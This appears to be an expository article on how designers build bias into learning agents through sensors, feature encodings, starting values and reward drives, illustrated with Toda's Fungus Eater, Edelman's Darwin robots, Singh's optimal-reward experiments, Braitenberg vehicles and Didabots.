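# Inbuilt drives, prewired senses and learned representations as sources of bias in what an artificial agent does

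## Where a designer can place a bias in a learning agent

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each act. Many such agents learn, so their past experience affects what they do. Before an agent has any experience, its designer has already decided which sensors it has, how it encodes what they register, how it behaves at first and which outcomes count as good. Each of these choices makes the agent more likely to learn some things than others, and is in that neutral sense a bias. It is an open question whether building in a drive, such as hunger, is much the same sort of intervention as prewiring the senses or supplying ready-made knowledge.

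### The agent and its loop

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning by trial and error, describes what an agent does as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation from its sensors, chooses one of the available actions (action selection), and then receives a number called the reward, which it uses to adjust how it will choose next time.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as going left seven times in ten in a given situation. The agent identifies the situation from its representation, an encoding of the world as a list of features such as the colour of the nearest object or the charge left in a battery. A designer can fix the representation beforehand or let the agent learn it.

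An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly wherever good things take preparation. Most learners therefore aim at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from a state or an act. Value is easy to confuse with reward, which is what the agent actually receives.

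The reward comes from a drive, a built-in, unlearned signal that marks some states or outcomes as good or bad for the agent. A robot with a hunger drive might receive a penalty of 1 for every step on which its energy store is low. What the robot learns can change how often it receives the penalty, but not the size of the penalty.

### The Solitary Fungus Eater

All these parts are easy to see in the Solitary Fungus Eater, an imaginary robot. The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda invented it in 1961, as Pfeifer (1994) recalls in *The "Fungus Eater Approach" to Emotion*. The robot mines uranium ore alone on a distant planet. Moving uses energy, its only fuel is a wild fungus that grows there, and it stops for good when its energy runs out.

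Toda gave his robot a pair of eyes with a fixed range. In their textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier retell the story with one sensor for vision and another, something like a Geiger counter, for ore. They add that Toda might not agree with their reading of him. Two sensors make the better example because a designer can change one without changing the other.

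The robot's only goal is to collect ore. Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, insist that survival is not part of this goal. Fungus matters only as fuel for collecting ore, and if the robot would collect the most ore by dying early, then dying early is the right plan. In the terms used above, ore carries reward and fungus carries none, but a path to fungus can have high value because the fuel lets the robot collect more ore.

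How high depends on the planet. Suppose the robot moves along a chain of forks, using one unit of fuel per step, and some forks offer fungus on one path and ore on the other. Let *p* be the chance of such a fork and *a* the number of steps one fungus fuels. Choosing a fungus over a lump of ore then gives the robot *a* more steps, which bring on average *pa* new chances at ore. If *pa* is below 1, the robot gives up more ore than it gains by choosing fungus, so the best policy is to take ore every time and starve when the first store of fuel is gone. If *pa* is above 1 and the robot has a fixed lifespan, the best policy is to gather fungus until the store will last to the end, or very nearly, and then take only ore.

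This robot does not learn. It has *p* and *a* from the start and follows a rule that Toda and his colleagues worked out on paper. A learning Fungus Eater would have to find a rule by walking about, and which rule it found would depend on how its designer had set it up.

### Four places on one robot

A designer can place a bias in the agent's sensors. If the Fungus Eater's Geiger counter is disconnected, buried ore produces the same observation as bare soil, so any policy must treat the two alike, and the robot walks past buried ore from its first step. Raising the reward for ore helps only if something the camera can register accompanies the ore. A designer can also vary a sensor's range. *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (Nakahara and Toda, 1964) treats the range of vision as a parameter, the number of forks ahead whose contents the robot can see. At zero, it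 would have to pick its path blind. The kind of sensor matters too. Pfeifer and Scheier point out that infrared sensors work well in the dark but are disturbed by daylight. A Fungus Eater with infrared in place of its camera would have reason to become nocturnal, even with the same reward and learning rule.

A designer can also place a bias in the features, for example by leaving the camera in place but discarding colour before the learner gets the picture. Programs that play Atari video games, a standard testbed, long worked this way. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual preparation, which shrinks the screen from 210 × 160 points to 84 × 84, turns it grey and stacks four frames together. If the fungus is red and the planet is littered with brown stones of the same shape and brightness, the robot can't tell them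 apart in grey. Its first good meal raises its estimate for stones as well as fungi, and it heads for the nearest stone. Unlike the signal from the dead Geiger counter, the colour did reach the robot, so a designer can let it back in. Hessel and colleagues did this for the Atari games by feeding full-colour, full-size images to a network that learned its own encoding.

A designer can also set the values or the policy with which the robot starts. Suppose ore gives a reward of 1 and fungus gives 0, the robot counts only immediate reward, and each time it tries an act it corrects its estimate for that act by a tenth of the error. If its estimate starts at 1 for ore, which is correct, and at 5 for fungus, the robot picks fungus at the first fork, before it has received any reward. It keeps picking fungus, and the estimate for fungus shrinks by a tenth each time. After sixteen tries that estimate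 is about 0.93, and the robot switches to ore. The bias therefore acts at once and then wears off. But if the estimate for ore starts at 0, a robot that always picks the option with the higher estimate never switches, because the estimate for fungus approaches 0 without reaching it and the robot never tries ore. Experience can erase a starting value only if the starting policy lets the robot have the relevant experience.

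The last place a designer can add a bias is the reward. Suppose the designer adds a hunger drive that gives the agent a reward of 2 for every fungus. This changes nothing at the first fork, because this kind of learner has no access to a reward it has not yet received. Once it has tried both paths often enough, its estimate for fungus settles near 2 and stays there, because every further meal confirms it. A subtler change is clipping, which Hessel and colleagues discuss as a common convenience. The designer limits every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so that learning behaves similarly across tasks. If every lump of ore is worth more than 1, a Fungus Eater with clipped rewards collects as many lumps as it can, regardless of their size.

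### Why no agent starts without a bias

A designer cannot avoid bias by keeping every setting neutral and letting experience decide, because no setting is neutral. An agent's experience covers only the cases it has met, so something else must determine how it generalises to the rest. This is the agent's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, use the term broadly to include a neural network's structure, its training method, and pretraining, in which the network learns from unlabelled data before it is trained on its task.

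The argument that a learner needs a bias rests on counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A learner must discover a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit these observations, and they divide evenly among the possible answers for 0, with 19¹⁵ rules for each. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but the rule that takes the remainder of *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) after division by 19 also fits the data, and it sends 0 to 9. A learner that gave every rule equal weight would know no more about where 0 goes after the three observations than before them.

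Evolution cannot create a bias from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule. Each day, the creatures that give the wrong answer for that day's number die. If the population starts as an even mixture of all possible rules, those that survive three days have only a one-in-nineteen chance of being right on the fourth, the same as guessing. The same counting argument applies to learning which biases tend to work from past problems, because that is also a learning problem.

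The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest rule that fits, but which rule is simplest depends on the representation. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give an example in *Limitations*, a section of their AI textbook. With three yes-or-no features, *x*, *y* and *z*, the rule "an odd number of them are true" needs a large decision tree. If the same situations are recoded so that one new feature is true exactly when an odd number of the original three are, the rule becomes a single feature. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. A designer who picks the Fungus Eater's features therefore also picks which lessons the robot will learn easily.

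This proves that some bias is necessary, but it doesn't support any particular one. Hand-built biases have a mixed record. Hessel and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, used neither AlphaGo's Go-specific settings nor its human games, yet it played Go better and could also learn chess and shogi. They think stronger biases speed up learning but narrow the range of problems an agent can learn to solve.

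### Three meanings of "comparable"

A drive and a piece of built-in knowledge might be called comparable if they produce the same behaviour. An observer could check this by watching the agents, but the result would depend on where they were watched. On a planet where *pa* is above 1, Toda's ore-only robot and a robot with a hunger drive both pass up ore for fungus, and Toda and Miyamae remark that the ore-only robot may well look determined to survive. Their behaviour differs late in life, when the ore-only robot has enough fuel to last and stops eating. Pfeifer and Scheier argue that behaviour comes from an agent and its surroundings together, so a rat that follows a wall need not contain anything that corresponds to wall-following. A claim of equal behaviour therefore has to specify the surroundings. It also has to specify the stage of learning, because the robot with the inflated estimate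 for fungus matches the robot with the hunger drive for only sixteen meals.

A reward and a feature seem to do different jobs in a design, since a reward ranks outcomes and a feature determines which situations count as alike. Hessel and colleagues similarly separate biases that shape the agent's objective from those that shape its interface to the world. One could still claim that rewards and features do the same job, so that a designer could replace one with the other. Goyal and Bengio lean this way when they describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", for which more data can often substitute.

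Kinds of bias may also differ in how reliably they produce the effect a designer wants, and in whether they bring side effects. Aiming directly at the objective can go wrong even in a toy problem. Hessel and colleagues put a simple learner on a chain of nine states, where each step left gave a reward of −1, each step right gave a small positive reward, and the far right end gave 9. Setting the discount factor γ close to 1, so that the agent would pursue the whole sum of rewards, made it learn worse than a γ between 0.5 and 0.9 did. Results were also sensitive to the interface settings. On a ring of eleven states, success depended on how many times the designer had the agent repeat each action. Goyal and Bengio observe that a learner's preference among solutions is sometimes implicit in its design and unintended by its designer.

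These meanings are distinct. A starting policy and a drive could produce the same behavior for years and still serve different functions. Two biases with the same function could also differ greatly in how well a designer can predict their results.

There are four competing views of how drives compare with built-in knowledge. One is that drives steer the learner, with a small fixed part of the agent directing a much larger part that starts out empty. Roboticists call the fixed part a value system, and the researcher Steven Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*. Another view is that prewired senses steer the agent as much as drives do, since an agent can learn only about what reaches it. Some theorists hold that drives and starting knowledge are interchangeable, and cite potential-based shaping, a way of adding reward without changing the best policy. Others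 argue that the concepts an agent has learned determine what a drive comes to mean.

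## The case that drives steer the learner

The designer of a Fungus Eater can't predict where the fungus will grow, what the ground will look like or how the robot's wheels will wear, and so can't specify the right move for every situation. But the designer can specify what counts as a good outcome, and a robot that receives a signal whenever it eats can learn the right moves by trial and error. On this view, a drive can determine which of the robot's many possible habits persist, while good eyes and a ready-made map cannot.

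Reaching for an object shows the appeal of using drives to steer learning. A program that fixed how far each joint should move would fail as soon as the arm grew or the hand carried a weight. The neuroscientists Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a built-in signal that activates when the hand nears its target and strengthens the connections that produced the movement. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, criticise the proposal at length, but they grant that it allows more flexible behaviour than a fixed motor program and copes with differences between bodies.

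### Why one evaluation must be unlearned

Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal that learns must have at least one innate way of evaluating changes in its behaviour. Something has to evaluate the changes that learning produces so that the good ones last. If the animal learned how to make that evaluation, a further evaluation must have guided that learning, and the series has to stop at one that wasn't learned. They call the mechanism that makes this innate evaluation a motivation system.

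Theories of learning often leave this mechanism out. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that animals repeat whatever is "pleasure-giving and beneficial", as though the two were the same. Batali and Grundy object that pleasure isn't a feature of the physical world, so a species has to evolve a tendency to feel it in conditions that help it reproduce. They find a similar gap in a simulation of learning and evolution that Hinton and Nowlan published in 1987, in which the experimenters themselves decided when a creature had reached the solution and should stop learning.

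The argument shows that a learner needs some unlearned evaluation, but not that the evaluation has to sit in a separate part of the agent or that it shapes behaviour more than the senses do. One crude signal, such as pain, would be enough to stop the regress.

Even a crude signal can influence much of what an agent learns to seek, though. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, in which reducing a need such as hunger reinforces the behaviour that led to the reduction. A neutral stimulus that regularly precedes the reduction becomes rewarding too. In reinforcement learning, the value function plays this role by assigning high value to states that tend to lead to reward. A Fungus Eater with a hunger drive could learn to seek out a ridge that overlooks a field of fungus, even if its designer did not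 know the ridge existed.

### Value systems and the robot Darwin VII

Edelman put the unlearned evaluation in a separate module, the value system. *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices* (Krichmar and Edelman, 2008) describes a module that sends a general signal to the rest of the brain without specifying which connections should change. The signal biases the changes taking place at each connection. Behaviour becomes more likely in similar situations if it brings a positive signal and less likely if it brings a negative one. The paper's biological examples include the dopamine system. Merrick (2010) distinguishes robots built on this plan from robots with drives in Hull's sense, which act to return some quantity to its best level.

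Edelman's group in San Diego tested the plan on a robot called Darwin VII. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes a wheeled base with a camera, microphones and a gripper, and a simulated brain of about 20,000 units that ran on a separate cluster of computers. The robot moved around a black-walled pen among metal cubes six centimetres wide. Cubes with stripes on the top and sides conducted electricity well, while those with white blobs on top conducted it poorly, and the two kinds gave off different tones. The gripper measured conductivity, which served as the robot's sense of taste, and the designers decided arbitrarily that high conductivity tasted good.

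Without any learning, Darwin VII drove forward, backed away from walls, tracked bright objects and closed its gripper on any block that entered it. Two groups of simulated neurons controlled its response to a block, one triggering approach and the other avoidance. A group took control when its activity exceeded the other's by a set amount. Fixed connections ran from taste to both groups and to the value system. The connections from vision and hearing to these same areas could change, and at first they were too weak to trigger anything.

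An untrained robot therefore picked up good and bad blocks alike. Each taste triggered one of the two innate responses and set off the value system. The value signal built up and died away over nine simulation cycles, or nearly two seconds, and during that time it altered the connections from the visual units responding to the stripes or blobs. After enough tastings, the sight of stripes could trigger approach without any taste. The sight of stripes also came to activate the value system before the gripper had closed.

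The group trained seven versions of the robot, with the same body and overall wiring plan but different random details. After ten encounters with each kind of block, the robots responded correctly more than 90% of the time, gripping the striped blocks and backing away from the blobbed ones without tasting them. Edelman also reports that when his group swapped the two tastes, the robot learned the new pairing. The robot came to approach stripes only because of how the striped blocks tasted, since nothing in its design favoured stripes themselves.

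Robots with similar designs learned quite different things when the group changed what set off the signal. In Darwin X, an infrared sensor activated the value system when the robot was over a patch of reflective paper that its camera couldn't detect. Over sixteen trials the robot learned to find the patch by the coloured strips on the walls, and its median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to about 224 in the last four. Krichmar and Edelman describe another robot that swerved whenever it came within twelve inches of a traffic cone. It used the sensor signal that triggered the swerve as an error signal and learned to slow down before bends, though nobody had programmed the route or the braking.

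These robots don't show what a drive can do by itself. Darwin VII's visual system had built-in detectors for blobs and for short horizontal and vertical lines, exactly the distinction its task required. If it had had colour detectors instead, it couldn't have linked the same drive to anything it saw. Edelman writes that such devices learn to categorise signals "without a priori instruction". That is true in the sense that nobody labelled the blocks, although the robot's designers chose its detectors.

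### Two subsystems in the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into a steering subsystem, which supplies drives and reflexes, and a learning subsystem, which acquires its contents during an animal's life. The steering subsystem also needs its own hard-wired sensory processing, since a drive can respond only to what has been detected. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) adopt this division and look for signs of it in the cells of each region. They assign the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus to the learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum to the steering subsystem. Their review article has not been peer-reviewed.

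Their evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells into types by the genes they use. One such project took six years and used 32 million cells (Siegel, 2023, *High-resolution atlas charts neural neighborhoods for more than 5,300 cell types*). Chen and Macosko report that the variety of cell types is greatest in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although most of the brain's neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. The Scientist's *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain* quotes Zeng, one of the atlas researchers, as saying that the team had assumed other parts of the brain would resemble the cortex.

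Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with two power laws. If a region has N neurons, its number of cell types grows roughly as Nᵏ. In the learning regions k is below 1, so doubling the number of neurons less than doubles the number of types. In the steering regions k is above 1. They attribute the difference to what each subsystem does. A general learning mechanism can grow by copying one unit many times, and they suggest that this is how the human cortex reached twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years. A reflex needs its own circuitry. Swallowing requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in sequence, while signals about breathing keep food out of the airway.

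They extend this explanation to drives. AlphaZero developed all its chess strategy from a very simple reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal can fail in many more ways than a chess program, so they think it needs a much longer list of things to seek and avoid. Some support for this comes from experiments in which researchers produced thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in these deep regions.

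The atlases document the variety of cells, but they are weaker evidence that this variety serves to steer learning. A region could have thousands of cell types because it runs hundreds of reflexes, such as swallowing, that play no part in training the cortex. Counting cell types can't distinguish these reflex circuits from circuits that supply rewards for learning. The review also isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the subsystem concept and for help during the writing. They also note that the fixed part isn't entirely fixed, since puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the relative strength of an animal's drives.

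### Choosing a reward for a particular learner

If drives steer, a designer has to decide which ones to install. The obvious choice is to reward exactly what the designer wants. Singh and colleagues show that this can be a poor choice, and they state the alternative as an optimisation problem. Call the learner A, and let F be the designer's own measure of how well a whole lifetime went, which they call fitness. The best reward function is

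r\* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the history of A learning from r

The average covers all the environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well. The agent learns from r and never receives F, while the designer compares the lifetimes that different choices of r produce. The candidates for r include F itself, turned into a reward, so the best candidate can't do worse than F and may do better.

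In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. F is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

The bird keeps count of what has followed each act in each state, and at every step it computes the best plan according to those counts. Its weakness is its representation. It treats its current observation (its position, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is present) as the whole situation, so its plans can't take account of which corridors it has just searched. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

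r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same act in the same state. The second part gives no reward for repeating an act immediately and a reward of nearly 1 for an act the bird hasn't tried for a long time, so it works as a drive for novelty. The researchers searched for the best weights and averaged the results over 200 simulated lifetimes.

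| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on novelty (β₂) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| The designer's own measure | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in its life. After finding a worm in one place, it kept predicting worms there, although none could appear there until it had eaten somewhere else. Moving at random did more than fifty times better because it at least took the bird into other corridors. The best reward made the bird search all the corridors systematically for its whole life. The bird still used its counts to make wrong predictions about where the worms were, but its drive toward novelty outweighed the error.

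The gap between r\* and F comes from the learner's limits. Given a long enough life and an adequate representation, a learner rewarded only for what the designer wants would eventually learn to achieve it, but real learners may not have the time. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in boxes but left the boxes empty for the first half of each agent's 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried penalized the agent 0.05 for each hungry step, but only 0.01 if a box was half-open. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and it had already learned the way to them when the food arrived. Animals also seem to have drives that don't serve an immediate need. Singh and colleagues cite hungry rats that explored new places instead of eating, and others that crossed electrified grids to explore.

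The novelty reward gave the bird a memory as well as a motive, however, so its success can't be credited to drives alone. The count c records what the bird has done recently, which its representation doesn't. A designer could have added to the bird's observations a list of the corridor ends visited since the last meal. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but it would have directly addressed the flaw in the bird's predictions and might have made the novelty drive much less useful. To that extent, a drive and a feature could serve the same purpose here. The best reward also depends on the learner, so a designer who gives the bird a better memory has to search for r\* again.

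### Too specific, too general, or adrift

Pfeifer and Scheier recommend value systems for robots but, according to Rohde and Di Paolo, also describe a trade-off. A very specific value system leaves the agent little flexibility, while a very general one doesn't constrain its behaviour enough to guide it. Darwin VII had a specific value system, which taught it to avoid blocks that conduct poorly. Given wooden blocks, some useful and some harmful, the robot would have learned to avoid them all. A value system that signalled only that the robot was still running would apply anywhere, but it would produce the same signal after almost every act.

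One solution is to install many specific drives, as Chen and Macosko think evolution has done. This loses some of the view's original appeal, because the designer must still list outcomes, if not behaviours, and the list can go out of date. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate when the days reach a certain length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds still migrate at the same time of year and miss the food.

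Rohde and Di Paolo think the problem is more fundamental, and they built a simulated robot to show why. It had two wheels and two light sensors, one angled to the left and one to the right. Each sensor registered whether a light was in its field of view, but not how near it was. In each generation, they scored thirty candidate controllers on how well they drove the robot to lights and on how closely the output of one extra neuron followed the robot's progress. They then kept the best third and varied them. The extra neuron had no effect on the wheels and was a counterpart to the value systems that neuroscientists find in brains.

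In the robot they analysed, the neuron's output was close to 0 when neither sensor or only the right one detected the light, about 0.5 when both did, and about 0.8 when only the left one did. The rule "light on the left is good" worked only because of how the robot drove. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, then approached in nearly straight stretches with both sensors active, making a small left turn whenever the right sensor lost the light. The stretches grew shorter as it got closer. On arrival it circled anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left. The neuron's output, averaged over a short time, rose steadily as the robot got closer to the light, although neither sensor could measure distance.

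The experimenters then used this signal to train the robot. They froze the neuron and let evolution, as a stand-in for learning, alter only the three connections from the sensors to the motors, keeping changes that raised the signal. The robot soon got worse at seeking light, and after 50 generations it was steering away from lights. The signal rewarded the robot for having light on its left and none on its right, which it could achieve in many ways without going near a lamp. Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift. The neuron still performed the same computation, but its output no longer meant "close to the light" because the way the robot moved had changed.

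This is strong evidence against value signals that are accurate only while the agent keeps behaving as it does now, but weaker evidence against drives in general. The "learning" was a search over three numbers, and no designer had chosen "light on the left" as a definition of success. Darwin VII had a more robust signal, because no change in its driving could make a blobbed block conduct well. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that a value system can work if it is fully separate from behaviour and the designer fixes its meaning beforehand, as roboticists have done in restricted experiments. But they argue that such an agent can never acquire a new value for circumstances its designer didn't foresee.

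In the robot controllers they evolved later, the extra neuron could influence the rest of the network, and in some it helped to steer by sending a motor an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal. Anyone recording from it would have found activity that rose with success and might have concluded that it was a value system. Researchers who record from real brains could make the same mistake. The stimulation experiments that Chen and Macosko cite are less prone to this error, because the researchers switched the cells on and observed what followed.

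### Tying the drive to stored energy

A defender of drives can reply that Rohde and Di Paolo's robot drifted because it could raise the signal just by turning. If the lamp charged a battery and the drive responded to the charge, any change in how the robot moved that made it lose the lamp would lower the signal, whatever the two sensors registered, and selection would discard the change. Rohde and Di Paolo didn't run this version, but the reasoning is sound as long as the charge is measured correctly and the robot can't interfere with the measurement. Batali and Grundy mention a similar design by Ackley and Littman, in which simulated creatures had an evaluation network that received signals for "health" and "energy", the same two quantities that determined which creatures died and which reproduced.

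A meal takes time to raise an animal's energy reserves, and by then the animal has done many other things that might have caused the increase. Animals get round this by judging food quickly by taste and learning about its effects afterwards. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* describes a method for separating the two, in which an animal licks one substance while a tube delivers another to its stomach. *MAVRIC* applies a similar division to a robot whose "food" is a tone. The robot gets an early reward for taking in the tone, and a slower simulated digestion confirms that reward later.

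The quick signal brings back some of the danger, since an agent can get the taste without the energy. In people, the signal also depends on what they have learned. In *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* (2026), participants saw a cue for sugar, sweetener or water and then received a sip of liquid. The cue was false on half of the sugar and sweetener trials. Calorie-free sweetener produced a stronger response in the midbrain when participants expected sugar. This is a single result from one small region, but it suggests that what people believe can alter the signal they are supposed to learn from.

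A drive that can't drift may still give too little guidance. The bird rewarded only for eating had to eat a worm to get the reward, so no change of habit could redefine the signal, but the bird nearly starved. A reward for novelty rescued it, though a bird can get that reward without eating anything. The boxes experiment shows the risk of rewarding something other than eating. Some of the reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, and those agents ate less because they didn't stop for the food.

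## The case that prewired senses steer as much as drives do

The simulated bird searched its corridors because searching brought it reward. Some much simpler machines look just as purposeful without any reward. Their designers chose only what the machines can sense and how the sensors affect the wheels. Prewired senses can also steer agents that learn, because a built-in detector can determine which experiences they learn from.

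### Seeking light without a drive

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) count his work and Toda's Fungus Eater among the origins of a method of studying minds by building simple but complete creatures.

One kind of vehicle has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each of its two wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it makes a motor turn. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. Suppose also that a reading of 1 moves a wheel at 10 centimetres per second and that the wheels are 10 centimetres apart. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel runs at 8 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 5. The vehicle curves towards its slower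 wheel, at a rate equal to the difference in speed divided by the distance between the wheels:

(8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second

Suppose a vehicle has two light sensors, each driving the wheel on its own side. With a lamp to its left, the left sensor reads 8 and the right reads 5, so the left wheel runs faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Both readings fall as it leaves, so it slows down until it barely moves in a dark corner. If the wires are crossed, the same readings run the left wheel at 5 and the right wheel at 8. The vehicle turns left at the same rate until it faces the lamp, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression.

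A third vehicle has straight wires, but light slows its motors. If each wheel's speed is 10 × (1 − reading), the left wheel runs at 2 and the right at 5, so this vehicle also turns towards the lamp. It slows as it approaches and stops close by, which Braitenberg called love.

None of these vehicles has a drive, because no signal inside them marks light as good or bad. An observer could still mistake the third vehicle for a robot that had learned to enjoy light. To tell them apart, the observer could put a sheet of glass in front of the lamp. A learner with a drive for light might eventually find a way around the glass, while the vehicle would stay pressed against it.

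The vehicles are imperfect evidence for the power of the senses, because crossing the wires changes the policy, the rule for acting. In such a simple machine, the choice of senses is hard to separate from the choice of policy. A designer could also cross the wires by swapping the positions of the two sensors and leaving every wire attached.

### Where the sensors sit

The Didabots make it easier to separate the influence of senses from that of drives. Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst used these small wheeled robots in a 1996 experiment. The robots detected nearby obstacles with infrared sensors and avoided them by following a rule: turn right if there is something on the left, turn left if there is something on the right, and otherwise drive on. In an arena scattered with cubes, they gathered the cubes into heaps.

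The robot pushed cubes into heaps, although its program had no instruction to do so. Its sensors pointed to the left and right of its nose, so it could not detect a cube directly ahead and pushed it along. When a second cube came within range of a sensor, the robot turned away and left the first cube beside the second. A heap is wider than a single cube, so it is more likely to trigger a sensor and less likely to lose cubes to a passing robot.

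Moving one of these sensors to the middle of the front removes the blind spot. The robot then detects cubes directly ahead and turns away from them, as it would from any other obstacle, so it no longer pushes them together. Both robots follow the same rule for avoiding obstacles, and neither has a reward.

Observers easily read more into such behaviour. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) discuss robots of this kind, which they call Swiss robots. In theory, a single robot would produce the same piles as a group, only more slowly. In practice, a lone robot often gets stuck, while in a group another robot eventually bumps it free. Pfeifer and Bongard attribute the apparent cooperation to how people watching interpret the robots' behaviour. Hoffmann and Pfeifer argue in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (2018) that coordinated behaviour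 often needs little or no internal representation, and give obstacle avoidance as an example.

However, heap-building that relies on a blind spot is fragile. A cube too wide to fit between the sensors' fields of view would trigger a sensor, and the robot would avoid it. The robots also pushed some cubes against the arena wall, and Maris and te Boekhorst counted those as lost. A learning robot rewarded for large heaps could in principle adapt to bigger cubes, whereas a Didabot would need someone to move its sensors again.

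The layout of the sensors can also make a task easier to control. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard, in *New Robotics*, give the example of the housefly, whose compound eye has its facets packed more closely towards the front. Some geometry explains why this helps. Suppose a fly moves straight ahead at speed *v* past an object at a sideways distance *D* from its path. If the object is at an angle θ from the direction of flight, its image moves across the eye at this rate:

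ω = (v / D) × sin²θ

An object at 30 degrees therefore appears to move only a quarter as fast as one directly to the side. With evenly spaced facets, the fly would need differently tuned motion detectors in different parts of the eye. But if the spacing also varies as *k* sin²θ, where *k* is a constant, the image takes the same time, *kD*/*v*, to pass from any facet to the next, so one kind of detector works everywhere. A robot with this eye, moving at constant speed, can keep a fixed distance from a wall by keeping that time constant.

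Pfeifer and colleagues say that experiments with artificial evolution on real robots achieved this kind of wall-following with sensors placed more densely towards the front. They add that a suitable layout can speed up learning considerably, because the layout and the robot's movements together produce regular patterns in the data. The movements matter as much as the layout, because the formula would no longer hold if the fly turned constantly instead of flying straight.

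### Learning about hands from objects that move

Fixed sensors can give a robot a fixed behaviour, but to steer a learner as much as drives do, they must also influence what it learns. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, tested this with a program that had to learn from unlabelled videos of people how to find hands and judge where a person was looking. Infants learn both early, even though hands constantly change shape and seldom stand out in an image.

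The researchers built in a detector for what they call mover events, in which something moving reaches a stationary thing and makes it move or change. The detector divides each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels. It registers a mover event when a cell has been stable for at least two seconds, motion enters it and leaves again within a second, and the cell then becomes stable with a different appearance. A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence. The detector has no description of a hand or a cup and works without separating objects from their background.

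The program took a larger patch around each event and treated it as a picture of a hand. To test this cue, Ullman and colleagues compared 2,500 patches chosen by the mover detector with 2,500 chosen by each of several more general methods.

| How the program chose patches | Share that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
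| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain some object | 0.2% |

The program trained a standard image classifier on the mover patches, using neighbouring patches as examples of non-hands. The first version was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly those grasping objects. It improved by tracking each detected hand for up to two seconds, which supplied pictures of the same hand in other shapes. It also learned where hands usually are relative to the face and the rest of the body, so it could recognise an unfamiliar hand shape from its position. After three rounds, its performance approached that of the same program trained on hands that people had labelled. Training and testing used 30 videos, about 65 minutes in total.

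The program learned about gaze from people's habit of looking at an object as they reach for it. At the start of each mover event, it stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the point of contact. It estimated where a new face was looking by taking a weighted average of the directions stored with the ten most similar faces. The researchers trained it on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each person in turn. On 807 test images, its accuracy came close to that of two human observers.

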